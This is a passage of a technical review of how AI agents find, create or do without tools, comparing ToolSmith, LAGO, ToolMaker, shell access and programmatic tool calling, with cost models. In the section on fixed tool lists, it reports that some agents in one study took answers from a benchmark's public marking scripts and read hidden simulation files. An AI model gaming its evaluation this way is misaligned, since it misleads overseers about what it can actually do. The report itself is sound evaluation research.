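6. When the library outgrows its limit, which was 500 in the tests, the system removes functions with little use.

In one worked example, the task is to find the molar mass of a gas with a density of 1.23 kg/m³ at 330 kelvin and 20 kilopascals. The library already had functions for the unit conversions and the final multiplication, but none for the volume of one mole. The model wrote one from the ideal gas law, V = RT/P. The volume is 8.314 × 330 / 20,000 = 0.1372 m³, or 137.2 litres, and multiplying it by the density gives the correct answer, 169 grams per mole. (The paper gives the volume as 13.738 litres, which would lead to 16.9 grams, but the code beside it produces the right volume.) Without tools, the model had answered 76.9.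 The model can now use the new function for any other gas.

The second worked example is less reassuring because its reference answer is wrong. The problem is to find how much silver a current of 8.46 amperes deposits on a tray in eight hours. Lu and colleagues take 33.98 grams as the correct answer, so they count their system's 31.6 grams, which is 7% off, as a success and another method's 285.6 grams as a failure. But eight hours is 28,800 seconds, and the standard formula gives 8.46 × 28,800 / 96,485 × 107.9, or about 272 grams. The reference answer is an eighth of that, roughly what one hour would deposit, and the method marked wrong was much closer. A system that keeps the tools that lead to the expected answer will keep bad tools if that answer is wrong.

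The main results use GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model. Starting with an empty library, the system scored 45% on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, compared with 37% for the best rival. It scored 30% against 24% on SciEval, and 62% against 56% on SciEvo. Lu and colleagues built SciEvo with their own method, so it may favor their system. The gain over using no tools is also uncertain on SciEvo, because one of the paper's tables lists GPT-3.5-turbo at 33% without tools, while another lists it at between 50% and 55% in each of the four subjects. On the second set of figures, the tools add about 9 points instead of 29.

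A library of tools from one field can also help the system in a neighbouring one. With tools from materials science, the model answered 56.1% of chemistry questions correctly, compared with 53.5% without tools. This rose to 59.5% when the system could add new tools. The approach takes extra time and computation on each problem, according to the paper.

### ToolSmith

ToolSmith, released in November 2026, makes tools before the agent starts work, using the agent's past failures to identify what it lacks. The agent answers questions about pictures by searching the web, and starts with eight basic tools, including text search, reverse image search and character recognition.

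Sun and colleagues ran the agent on 9,174 training questions. For each wrong answer, a model given the correct answer judged whether the agent had used the right tool badly, the search had returned poor results, the question was unanswerable, or the agent had lacked a tool. Only the last counts as a capability gap. ToolSmith sorted the gaps into 500 groups by similarity, took one example from each, and set aside those that an existing tool seemed to cover.

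GPT-5 then wrote a tool for each remaining gap. Its instructions included six good examples and one bad one, and told it to take names and other specifics as inputs instead of writing them into the code. Each tool then had to pass two gates:

- The first gate scans the code for forbidden operations and runs it once on a dummy input, with a limit of ten seconds.
- At the second gate, a model reviews the code and gives it marks from 0 to 5 for using its inputs, describing a general class of queries, handling odd inputs and suiting the original task. The average must be at least 3, and no mark may be below 1.

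If a tool fails, GPT-5 gets the reason and can try again up to two times. ToolSmith also rejects tools whose descriptions closely match an existing one. The gates caught, for example, a tool described as looking up the wind speed of any hurricane that searched only for the name Ernesto. 264 tools passed. Writing them and diagnosing the failures cost $41.44, or about 16 cents per accepted tool, on top of the cost of the original 9,174 runs.

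When a question arrives, the agent sees its eight basic tools and the ten new ones that best match the question. Sun and colleagues tested three models on unseen questions from the three datasets behind the tools, and on ten benchmarks that had played no part in making them. The figures are average accuracy before and after adding the new tools:

| Model using the tools | Three familiar datasets | Ten new benchmarks |
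|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.9% → 50.1% | 26.6% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.5% → 57.1% | 31.3% → 34.3% |
| GPT-5 | 51.8% → 52.8% | 39.8% → 42.2% |

The gains are small but appear for every model. The two larger models improved on all ten new benchmarks. The smallest improved on seven, although the paper's text reports eight.

Many of the useful tools only called the agent's basic tools in a better order. For one question, the agent was given a photograph of a man and had to find when he had given $50 million to create the Hastings Initiative. With only the basic tools, the agent searched before identifying him and credited the gift to Eric Schmidt. A new tool first identified him as Reed Hastings, then found the year with one text search.

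Which model wrote the tools mattered a great deal. On two benchmarks, tools written by GPT-5 raised the smallest model's accuracy by 3 and 4 points. Tools the smallest model wrote for itself lowered its accuracy by 3 points on each benchmark, even though they had passed the same gates.

ToolSmith has the correct answer to every question that prompted a tool, but neither gate requires the tool to produce it. The first gate checks that the code runs, and the second checks that it looks sensible to another model. Sun and colleagues found that the losses came mainly from a few tools that returned wrong information. Running each candidate on its original question and some similar unseen ones might have caught these tools before the agent relied on them.

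### Wrapping code that already exists

An agent can also combine finding and creating by building a new tool around existing software. The agent still writes a schema and some code, but relies on an existing service or package for the hard part. Wölflein and colleagues argue that tools written from scratch tend to be too simple for real research, which may depend on trained models and private medical data that no agent could recreate.

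*Advanced Tool Learning and Selection System (ATLASS)* can build tools that call online services. When a required tool needs an API, another agent first searches the web for the current documentation, because the model's knowledge of the API may be out of date, and the system asks the user for an access key. The model then writes the tool, and a person must read and approve the code before it runs. The paper is inconsistent about how the key is handled. It describes putting the key in the model's prompt, but it also describes a clearly safer method, in which the system inserts the key into the code afterwards so that the model never receives it.

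With GPT-4, a request cost about 10 cents when ATLASS had to make the tool and 6 cents when the tool was already in its library. ATLASS could read the invoices by connecting to a commercial scan-reading service, without installing anything. The paper compares ATLASS with LATM only through a checklist of eight tasks, which shows which kinds of tool each system can make but not how reliably it makes them.

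Wölflein and colleagues' ToolMaker turns the code behind a research paper into a tool. A person supplies a one-sentence description of the task, the address of the code repository, and a list of inputs with an example value for each. ToolMaker first installs the software in a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, and saves a snapshot. It then explores the code, makes a plan and writes a Python function. It runs the function on the example, and a model judges whether the output is plausible. If not, an agent investigates the cause and the model rewrites the function. ToolMaker returns to the clean snapshot before every attempt so that leftover files can't hide a fault. It keeps a summary of earlier attempts so that the model is less likely to repeat a mistake.

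One task was to train a classifier on microscope images of tissue. ToolMaker found through failed attempts that it first had to extract numerical features from the images, and it produced a working tool after nine rounds of correction.

With GPT-4o, ToolMaker produced correct tools for 12 of 15 tasks, mostly medical ones, at an average cost of $0.94. A tool counted as correct if it passed every held-out test. OpenHands, a general software engineering agent, produced correct tools for 3 of the 15, at $0.15 each. The person's example can matter a lot. One near miss was a tool for predicting protein structure, which failed on a sequence that contained a placeholder for an unknown part. When the researchers put such a placeholder in the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed all its tests.

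The researchers had picked repositories that they could install and run themselves, so 80% is probably too high for research code in general. *ToolRosella* (2026) used a larger set and converted about 75 of 122 scientific repositories (61.5%) after rounds of repair. These yielded 1,580 tools, and the system worked 4.4 times as fast as human engineers. Agents using the tools completed 84% of their tasks. The tools helped most where a fixed, curated collection had nothing suitable, as expected from the long-tail argument.

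### Generating whole agents

Sometimes the unmet requirement is a job with many steps, and the system creates an agent to do it. Most of the code already exists, because the new agent runs on an ordinary model and harness. The system has to write the agent's instructions, choose its tools and decide when it should stop. Work on automated agent design also covers how several agents divide a job. *AutoRAS* (2026) presents automated design as a complement to expert design by hand, because it can try many designs quickly. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tests whether general coding agents can build and improve agent systems in several fields.

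Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LAGO*, describe a system that generates agents and keeps them in a library. A meta-agent splits a task into parts and looks in the library for an agent that suits each part. If none does, it spawns one from a specification. Each agent has four components:

o = (spec, π, β, v)

Here spec is the specification, which sets out the role, goal, permitted tools, form of the inputs and outputs, and limits on the run. π is the policy, a model that chooses actions and calls tools in a loop. β is the stopping condition, and v is a verifier that checks the result.

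For the invoices, the specification could describe a bookkeeping agent that may list files, call `read_invoice` and write to one spreadsheet, but may not send email. The agent would stop when every file had a total or a recorded error. Its verifier could check that the spreadsheet accounts for all forty files.

A new agent enters the library if it passes this rule:

admit if task score ≥ θ₁ and novelty ≥ θ₂

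The task score comes from the verifier, and novelty measures how much the agent differs from those already in the library. θ₁ and θ₂ are their minimum values. LAGO later merges similar agents and removes those it rarely uses or that fail a retest. It also records each agent's model, tools and instructions, so a developer can trace a change in behaviour.

Wu and colleagues tested LAGO on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults from GitHub. With the small open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in every role, LAGO fixed 58.6% of them. On 150 of the tasks, they compared it with two other systems using the same model. A simple single agent, mini-SWE-agent, fixed 49.3%, a stronger one called Terminus 2 fixed 57.3%, and LAGO fixed 60.3%. The 60.3% can't be exact, because 90 tasks out of 150 would be 60.0% and 91 would be 60.7%. LAGO's lead over Terminus 2 is well within the margin of error of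 about 8 points. Both other systems have scored between 59.8% and 61.6% with this model when they had a larger context window. So LAGO clearly beat the simple agent under these conditions, but the test doesn't show that generating agents is better than giving one good agent a larger context window.

In a smaller test on 50 tasks, the researchers checked which parts of LAGO helped. The full system fixed 30 faults, compared with 24 without the library. When they kept the library but shuffled the content of the reused agents, it fixed 28, so only part of the benefit seems to have come from retrieving the right content. With so few tasks, all of these differences could be due to chance.

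The quality of the specifications seems to matter as much for agents as the schema does for tools. On 50 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a single agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed 34%. LAGO fixed 50% when the same model both wrote the specifications and carried them out. When the smaller Qwen3-30B wrote them and DeepSeek-V3.2 carried them out, LAGO fixed only 34%. Training Qwen3-30B on examples of successful specifications raised this to 40%. With the trained model, LAGO solved five tasks it had previously failed, but it failed two it had previously solved because the new instructions were so narrow that the working agents missed unusual cases.

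## The case for neither: a general shell, or a fixed set of approved tools

Searching and creating both assume that an agent that lacks a capability should get a new tool. Some developers would instead give it a general shell and let it write what it needs on the spot, without a registry or a tool library. Others would limit it to a short list of tools that people have approved.

### Why a shell might be enough

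The argument for the shell starts from what models already know. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* that the harness resends MCP tool descriptions with every request, whereas models have already learned common command-line programs from manuals, tutorials and public code. A model can propose a change to code on GitHub by writing `gh pr create` with a title and description. If it doesn't know a program, it can run the program with `--help` and read the instructions.

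For the invoices, one line would do much of the work:

```
for f in invoices/2026/*.png; do tesseract "$f" stdout -l por; done | grep -i "total"
```

This runs Tesseract, a free character recognition program, on every scan and keeps the lines that mention a total. The agent then has to work out which of those totals include tax.

*How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* argues that an agent can use Bash, the most common shell, to combine Python, databases and compilers without the developer having to "predict every useful operation".

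### The Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon comparison

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested this on office work. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, gave Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks through five interfaces:

- typed tools only, meaning tools with fixed schemas that the model calls directly
- typed tools and a shell
- a shell only
- a shell and a folder where the agent can save tools it writes and use them on later tasks
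- programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a program that can act only through the typed tools

TheAgentCompany, the first benchmark, simulates a software company with four online services and 17 artificial colleagues. In one of its 174 tasks, the agent screens CVs in a file store against hiring requirements in a chat channel. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. Both benchmarks give partial credit. The table shows the average score, with the tokens per task in brackets:

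| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus-4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus-4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% (945k) | 45.3% (465k) | 41.1% (397k) | 39.8% (328k) |
| Typed tools and shell | 67.2% (569k) | 66.3% (508k) | 47.2% (396k) | 45.5% (257k) |
| Shell | 69.4% (264k) | 67.1% (377k) | 48.5% (215k) | 44.6% (176k) |
| Shell and saved tools | 67.1% (249k) | 66.4% (436k) | 46.9% (237k) | 45.9% (228k) |
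| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% (406k) | 45.1% (242k) | 40.1% (337k) | 37.8% (256k) |

The shell alone beat typed tools by 21.8 to 24.5 points on TheAgentCompany and by 4.8 to 7.4 on APEX-Agents. It used 19% to 72% fewer tokens and was cheaper in all four cases. With Opus-4.8 on TheAgentCompany, switching from typed tools to the shell cut the cost per task from $1.20 to $0.37 and raised the share of tasks that the agent fully completed from 24% to 51%. The shell's lead was largest in software engineering, while in corporate law all five interfaces scored about the same.

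Adding typed tools to the shell changed the average score by −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany and −0.2 on APEX-Agents. Adding a store of saved tools changed it by −1.6 and −0.2, and agents reused only some of those tools on later tasks. The 95% confidence intervals for all four differences exclude gains above 2.0 points, so any gain was small.

### What the shell could reach

The shell may have done better because it is a better way to act, or because the typed tools could not do everything the tasks required. TheAgentCompany comes without a tool catalogue, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 tools for it, which do not cover everything a shell can do. Agents with only typed tools failed mostly by leaving work incomplete or running into access problems, which would be expected if the catalogue had gaps. APEX-Agents came with its own 20 tools, and the shell's lead there was much smaller, though the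 tasks were also very different.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation more directly. They work at ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company services, and ran 729 tasks on three business platforms. Agents completed 33% to 39% of the tasks with existing MCP servers, depending on the model, and 73% to 79% with a shell. Many tasks were impossible with the tools supplied. On ServiceNow's own platform, 210 of the 330 tasks needed something that none of the server's 83 tools offered, such as ordering an item from a catalogue. On the tasks that every type of agent could in principle do, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 52% with the tools and 73% with the shell, partly because a tool often let it fill in only a few of a record's fields.

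The researchers then replaced the catalogue with a single tool, `api_call`, which sends any request to the platform's API. The agent had no shell and no files. With Sonnet 4.6, it completed 73.5% of the tasks at $0.15 each, compared with 72.7% at $0.56 for the shell. With Opus 4.6, it completed 79.2%, compared with 78.7% for the shell. On these tasks, the shell's advantage came almost entirely from being able to send any request.

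When a command line and MCP offer exactly the same operations, the choice between them can matter a great deal to a particular model on a particular task, but neither is consistently better. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, built matching command-line and MCP versions of three simulated environments. The small model Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with MCP on household tasks, but 59.5 with commands and 64.4 with MCP on online shopping.

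### Whether a shell replaces registries and libraries

Mak and colleagues' result provides little evidence about registries, because their agents worked with services that somebody had already set up. The researchers used an older version of APEX-Agents to avoid a paid source of financial data. The main reason to have a registry is to help agents find services that nobody has connected, and no agent in the study had to do that. If the invoices were behind a paid service that the agent had never heard of, the agent would not find that service with a shell alone.

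A shell also gives an agent access to a registry, because package managers such as pip download software that other people have published. In the study, agents saved a tool called `rapidocr_pdf.py`, apparently named after RapidOCR, an existing package for character recognition. An agent that remembers a package's name can install it without searching, but it still runs code written by a stranger.

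The evidence on libraries is mixed. Bechard and colleagues let an agent with a shell keep notes and scripts between tasks. Its success rate rose by 5.3 points on ERPNext, a less common platform for business records, by 3.4 on ServiceNow and by 1.6 on GitLab, a widely used code-management site. The cost per task fell by 44% on ServiceNow but rose slightly on GitLab. The agent mostly saved facts it had learned by trial and error, such as the correct names of fields, rather than code. It saved only two files for GitLab, presumably because the model already knew that platform well. The agent went through each platform once, in a fixed order, so the exact gains are uncertain. Still, a record of a system's quirks seems more worth keeping than a script the model could easily rewrite.

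### Where a shell does worse

A specialised tool can work better than a shell for questions about structured data. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026), by the evaluation company Braintrust, tested agents on questions about a collection of GitHub issues, such as how many open issues mentioned security. An agent that queried a database answered every question correctly. An agent that searched the same data in files with a shell answered 52.7% correctly and cost 6.5 times as much. The gap narrowed considerably after the testers fixed slow shell software and errors in the test, including five questions with faulty reference answers. The most reliable agent used both tools, querying the database and then checking the answer in the files, which took about twice as many tokens as using the database alone.

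A shell also suits some models better than others. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a shell alone with a shell plus tools for reading, searching and editing files. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the extra tools raised the share of faults fixed by the largest of three Nemotron models from 65.8% to 69.4% and cut its cost by about half. The smallest fell from 25.2% to 10.2% and tended to keep calling the tools it no longer had. Overall ability doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Mistral-Medium-3.5 was the most accurate of the four models with the full set of tools but fell from 68.6% to 45.4% with the shell alone.

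The savings vary just as much. Alier Forment and colleagues ran the same six GitHub steps in seven harnesses, using five models. In thirteen matched pairs of runs, using MCP cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as using the shell. The choice of harness had a more consistent effect. Two minimal harnesses that do not support MCP completed every run. The other five cost 5 to 28 times as much as those two, even when they also used only a shell.

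### The case for a fixed list

People who favour a fixed list accept that the agent will fail at some tasks it could have done with a shell. In return, they can know what it is able to do before it starts. A person can review sixty tools, but not every program that a model might write. Each tool can have its own permissions, so an agent can be allowed to read invoices but not pay them. A log of tool names and inputs is also easier to check than a set of shell scripts. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026), a qualitative comparison, rates command lines ahead on setup, speed and cost, and MCP ahead on security and governance, because MCP connectors expose only the operations that somebody has declared.

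During development, some of Mak and colleagues' agents with a shell found the benchmark's marking scripts in a public code repository and took the answers from them. Others read the files behind the simulated colleagues instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the reported runs. When agents have a shell, researchers have to discover each shortcut before they can close it, whereas a catalogue contains only what someone has added.

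But a fixed list restricts an agent only if the tools on it are narrow. On 12 of the ServiceNow tasks, Bechard and colleagues' agent had no tool that could reach the data, so it used the tools it had to create a script on the server and run it. The `api_call` tool is also broad, by design. Its breadth made it so successful, but approving it means approving whatever the agent's account is allowed to do, which a fixed list is supposed to prevent.

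Bechard and colleagues prefer restricting the agent's account and environment to restricting its list of tools. They suggest running the shell in a container that can connect only to the platform, using a read-only account when the agent only needs to read, and keeping the password in a separate program. They argue that banning individual commands does little, because a single permitted program that sends web requests can reach the entire API. These restrictions are sensible, but the researchers did not test them against attacks, and in their experiments the agent could read its login credentials.

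### Programs that can call only approved tools

Programmatic tool calling keeps the fixed list but lets the model combine the tools in code. If the approved tools include `list_files` and `read_invoice`, the model could write:

```python
totals = {}
unread = []
for file in list_files("invoices/2026"):
    page = read_invoice(file)
    if "error" in page:
        unread.append(file)
    else:
        month = page["date"][:7]
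        totals[month] = totals.get(month, 0) + page["total"]
print(totals, unread)
```

The program runs in a sandbox and pauses at each tool call while the developer's software runs the tool and returns the result. Only the last line's output reaches the model: the monthly totals and the names of any files the tool could not read. With direct calls, all forty results would enter the model's context window, and the model would have to add them up itself. In an example from Anthropic, a program checks twenty employees' travel expenses and reduces about 200 kilobytes of data to one kilobyte.

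OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a sandbox in which a program cannot install packages, connect directly to the network or start other programs. The program can affect outside systems only through the tools the developer has enabled. The developer can enable a shell as one of those tools, but that would undo much of the restriction.

The savings depend on the task. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports about 38% fewer billed input tokens on a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, with no change in accuracy. On a customer service benchmark where each turn needed only one or two calls in sequence, programmatic calling cost about 8% more.

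Older models can struggle to write the programs. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with direct calls on 309 test requests, and 11 of 14 models did at least as well with programs. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 72.2% with direct calls to 82.8% with programs, but GPT-4o's fell from 81.9% to 55.0% because it wrote line breaks incorrectly and many of its scripts would not run. The test checked only whether a model made the right calls, not whether it could finish a whole job.

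When Mak and colleagues' study tested whole jobs, programmatic tool calling used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than direct calls to the same tools. Its average score was 3.5 points higher than that of direct calls on TheAgentCompany, with no detectable difference on APEX-Agents. But it scored 21.2 points below the shell on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 points below it on APEX-Agents. Since these programs can loop and combine results much as a shell script does, the gap is further evidence that the shell scored higher because it could reach operations outside the catalogue. Failed calls may also explain part of the gap, since only 65% of the programmatic calls on TheAgentCompany succeeded, compared with 92% of the shell calls.

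Mak and colleagues still recommend programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules require an approved catalogue of tools. Those rules exclude a shell, leaving direct calls as the alternative, and programs did about as well as direct calls or better, at a lower cost. OpenAI advises direct calls by default for actions that change data or need approval, so that it stays clear what somebody has authorised. An agent could use a program to read all forty invoices, but would make a separate direct call, with a person's approval, to pay one.

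## How an agent decides whether to search or create

An agent that can search a registry and write code needs a way to choose between them, because it can't tell in advance whether the registry has what it needs. Systems with the simplest rules compare the request with existing tools. Others wait until a tool fails, try several options at once, or leave the choice to the model.

### Similarity thresholds

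Sun and colleagues' ToolSmith, which makes tools from an agent's past failures, uses a threshold. For each capability gap g, it compares the wording of the gap with the description of every tool t and takes the best score:

best match = max over all tools t of cos(g, t)

If the best match scores above 0.40, ToolSmith treats the gap as covered by an existing tool. Otherwise it writes a new one. The vectors come from TF-IDF and have one number per word, which is the word's count in the text multiplied by a rarity weight like the one in BM25. As with BM25, two texts score well only if they share words. Sun and colleagues consider this sufficient because tool descriptions are short and use a narrow vocabulary, and the check only has to catch obvious overlaps.

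The rule can miss a suitable tool or accept an unsuitable one. Suppose the gap is "read the totals on scanned invoices", and the system ignores words like "the" and "on" and gives the rest equal weight. A tool described as "extract text from photographed documents" could do the job, but it shares no main words with the gap and scores 0, so the system misses it and writes a duplicate. A tool described as "send scanned invoices to accountant" shares two of its four main words with the gap and scores 2 / (√4 × √4) = 0.50. The system accepts it, even though it doesn't read invoices. A threshold of 0.60 would reject this tool, but it would also reject more of the suitable tools that share only some words with the request.

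Both problems came up at the payments company PayPal. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes the company's search over more than 2,000 internal tools. One test query was to send a message on Slack, but PayPal uses Microsoft Teams. Keyword search found nothing because no tool description contained "Slack", but embedding search found the Teams tool. Another query was to schedule a meeting and send invitations. The top result covered the right subject but performed the wrong action. It was a tool for responding to meetings, whose description also mentions scheduling and sending. The tool that creates meetings came second.

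After writing a tool, ToolSmith compares its description with those of existing tools a second time, and rejects the tool if any similarity score is 0.55 or higher. In a trial on 300 questions, GPT-5 had 73 gaps to fill. Fifty of its tools passed the checks, and ToolSmith skipped the other 23 as near-duplicates. But both comparisons use TF-IDF, so a second scan reader described in different words would pass both.

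### Learning from failures and trials

LAGO, Wu and colleagues' system for generating agents, also takes past failures into account. It creates a new agent when the library has no suitable one, when attempts to reuse one have consistently failed, or when the task seems to need a new skill. For example, if a stored bookkeeping agent keeps wrongly leaving tax out of its totals, a similarity rule would keep choosing it because its description still fits the request. LAGO could replace it if its verifier detects the error.

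Creating an agent and keeping it are separate decisions in LAGO, so a new agent that fails the novelty test can still finish its task without entering the library. Like Test-Time Tool Evolution, LAGO is designed to solve as many tasks as possible with a small library, but it also rewards better results.

In one run of 150 tasks, LAGO reused an agent 276 times and created a new one 51 times, a reuse rate of 84%. The library started with 123 agents, fell to about 80 when LAGO merged duplicates, and ended with 86. A high reuse rate doesn't necessarily mean that the choices were good. Of three model combinations that Wu and colleagues compared, the one with the lowest reuse rate, 79%, scored best on their hardest software tasks.

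Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, avoided having to choose in advance. For each problem, a small model called CodeLlama wrote five programs in each of three modes:

- **Import:** use functions already in the toolbox.
- **Create:** write a new function and use it.
- **Skip:** use only basic functions, without the toolbox.

TroVE ran all fifteen programs, dropped any that failed, and kept the most common answer. If answers tied, it chose the program with the fewest operations. It then added any new function in the chosen program to the toolbox.

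On MATH, a set of competition problems, TroVE scored 20%, compared with 12% for skip mode alone. But Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) found in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* that the comparison was unfair because TroVE had more attempts at each problem. With fifteen attempts per problem, skip mode alone scored 24%. TroVE scored 22% in their rerun, and 25% after they corrected how its code selected the winning answer. The remaining one-point lead was not statistically significant, so nearly all of the original gain came from extra attempts.

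Sesterhenn and colleagues also found that at least one of the fifteen answers was correct for 44% of problems with TroVE and 43% with skip mode. Recognising a correct answer would therefore have helped far more than choosing better between importing and creating.

A newer method applies the same idea to existing tools. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) describes an agent that investigates each candidate tool in a separate branch, then brings back to the main task only the results from the tools it adopts. For the invoices, the agent could try three scan readers on a page whose total the user knows. This protects well against tools with misleading descriptions, but the agent uses compute on every branch, including the ones it abandons.

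### Leaving the choice to the model

Some systems offer creation as another action. In *SEARL* (2026), the model can choose a tool-creation tool just as it would choose a web search. The model supplies a name, a description, code and inputs, and the call creates the new tool and runs it immediately. In *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026), when the model chooses to create a tool, the system first produces a "build ticket" to check that the tool is necessary.

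Wang and colleagues let the model choose one of TroVE's three modes, and the results became much worse. These were preliminary tests for a 2024 paper, so they provide little evidence about current models.

Training might improve the choice. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write and use tools. If its pool has a tool for a problem's category, the model uses that tool. Otherwise it builds one from four solved examples. A new tool enters the pool if it helps to answer at least one of sixteen hidden questions, which is a lenient test. On ten types of problem that were absent from training, the model scored about 80%, compared with 56% for TroVE with the same base model. However, the training problems came with category labels that settled whether a suitable tool existed, and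 users' requests don't have such labels.

Companies mostly instruct their agents on how to search. PayPal's agents see only two tools, one that searches the catalogue and one that runs a tool from the results. PayPal describes the search tool as a "REQUIRED FIRST STEP" and tells agents, "Never guess a tool name." The two tools' descriptions contain the whole procedure, so the same setup works in Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex without changes to those programs.

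GitHub's documentation describes tool search in Copilot's command-line coding agent, which keeps its built-in tools loaded. Codex gives the user more control. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists a command for browsing plugins and installing suggested ones. *Filter plugin install suggestions by installed apps* (nm-openai, 2026) describes a May 2026 change to Codex that keeps a fixed list of suggestions for users with no plugins and allows other suggestions from two marketplaces that OpenAI trusts. None of these sources compares the effort of searching with that of writing a script, which a coding agent can usually do with its ordinary tools.

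### The cost of searching first

A simple model shows when searching first is worthwhile. Let s be the cost of a search and m the cost of creating a tool. The search finds a working tool with probability p. With probability f, the agent instead accepts a wrong tool, which causes a loss L. In the remaining cases it finds nothing suitable and creates a tool after all. The expected cost is

cost of searching first = s + fL + (1 − p − f)m

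Creating a tool immediately costs m, so searching first is cheaper when

s + fL < (p + f)m

As an illustration, suppose a search uses 5,000 tokens and creating a tool uses 60,000. If the agent never accepts a wrong tool, searching first is worthwhile when p, the chance of finding the right tool, exceeds 5,000 / 60,000, or about 8%. If f, the chance of accepting a wrong tool, is 10%, and each wrong tool causes a loss equivalent to 300,000 tokens, the search and the expected loss together come to 35,000 tokens. Now p + f must exceed 58%, so p must exceed 48%. If f is above about 18%, searching first is worse than creating a tool immediately, even if all the remaining searches find the right tool.

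The same reasoning gives a rule for accepting a tool once the search is over. If the tool works with probability q, accepting it has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, whereas creating one costs m. The agent should accept the tool only if

q > 1 − m / L

With the figures above, the agent should be at least 80% confident that the tool works. If a mistake wastes only 100,000 tokens, 40% is enough. The agent therefore needs much less confidence to use a tool that suggests file names than one that prepares tax returns. ToolSmith's similarity score of 0.40 measures only how much the wording overlaps, not the probability that the tool works.

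The model so far is too favourable to creation because it assumes that every new tool works. Let g be the probability that a created tool is wrong and the agent fails to notice, at the same loss L. Creation then costs m + gL, and the condition becomes

s + fL < (p + f)(m + gL)

If g is also 10%, creation takes 90,000 tokens instead of 60,000, and p only has to exceed about 29% instead of 48%. So an agent that writes unreliable code has more reason to search, even if the registry sometimes returns misleading results.

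Figures from ToolSmith and PayPal suggest that the ratio of s to m is realistic. ToolSmith used about 9 million tokens to produce 264 accepted tools, or 34,000 per tool, including failed attempts and the diagnosis of gaps. At PayPal, a search returned five tools, which averaged about 2,500 tokens in total. If there were no risk of a wrong tool, searching first would save tokens on average if it succeeded more than about 7% of the time.

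Searching looks even cheaper when measured in money. At the prices in Sun and colleagues' study, output tokens cost eight times as much as input tokens, and writing code produces many of them. Reading 2,500 tokens of search results would cost about 0.3 cents, compared with about 16 cents for each ToolSmith tool, so searching first would break even if about one search in fifty succeeded. This leaves out the cost of running the search service and of any person who has to vet the result.

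One search can also serve several calls. In 24 hours, PayPal's agents searched 1,926 times and completed 8,694 tool calls through the search system, or about 4.5 per search. The loss L is much harder to estimate. A failed call might waste a few thousand tokens, but a wrong tax total could take an accountant hours to find.

### How often an agent must use a tool before keeping it pays

An agent that creates a tool also has to decide whether to keep it. Let a be the cost of writing throwaway code for a task and u the cost of calling a stored tool. After n uses, throwaway code has cost na, while the stored tool has cost m + nu. The two are equal when

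n = m / (a − u)

Suppose throwaway code takes 15,000 tokens per use and a call to the stored tool takes 3,000. If m is 60,000, the tool breaks even after 60,000 / 12,000 = 5 uses. A user who processes invoices once a month would start to save tokens in the sixth month. If a better model could write the throwaway code in 8,000 tokens and the other numbers stayed the same, the tool would break even after 12 uses, or a year. The calculation leaves out the benefit of reading every invoice the same way, which may matter more to the user than the tokens.

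Agents write many files that they never reuse. In the desktop tests in *CUAWright*, the agent running GPT-5.6 Sol created 776 executable files, about nine for each task in which it created any. It ran only 192 of them, or 25%, in more than one command, and some of those repeat runs may have been retries after an error. The other files are much like throwaway code, except that the agent saved them.

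Systems set very different limits for keeping a tool. After n problems, TroVE removed functions with fewer than ½ log₁₀ n uses. After 1,000 problems the limit was 1.5, so a function that had been useful twice could stay. *MetaForge* (2026) uses a relative limit when its tool pool is full. It first keeps tools whose use is at or above

Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ mark the bottom and top quarters of the usage counts. If those were 2 and 6 uses, a tool would need 12. MetaForge then fills the remaining places with new tools, giving priority to those that the most training examples called for. This gives a new tool a chance before it has any record of use.

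ToolSmith's results suggest that it is seldom worth making tools for the rarest gaps. With 250 groups of gaps, it produced 145 tools and raised the smallest model's accuracy on one benchmark from 55.0% to 57.4%. Accuracy was 58.0% with 500 groups and 264 tools, and 57.5% with 750 groups and 298 tools. The extra tools brought little visible benefit, and the differences between the three libraries are small enough to be noise.

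### Whether models can tell that they need a tool

An agent has to recognise that it needs a tool before it can choose between searching for one and creating one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that tests this with 2,700 tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask for a fact about an invented place, which the model can find only with the tool. The tasks also cover arithmetic and multi-step procedures.

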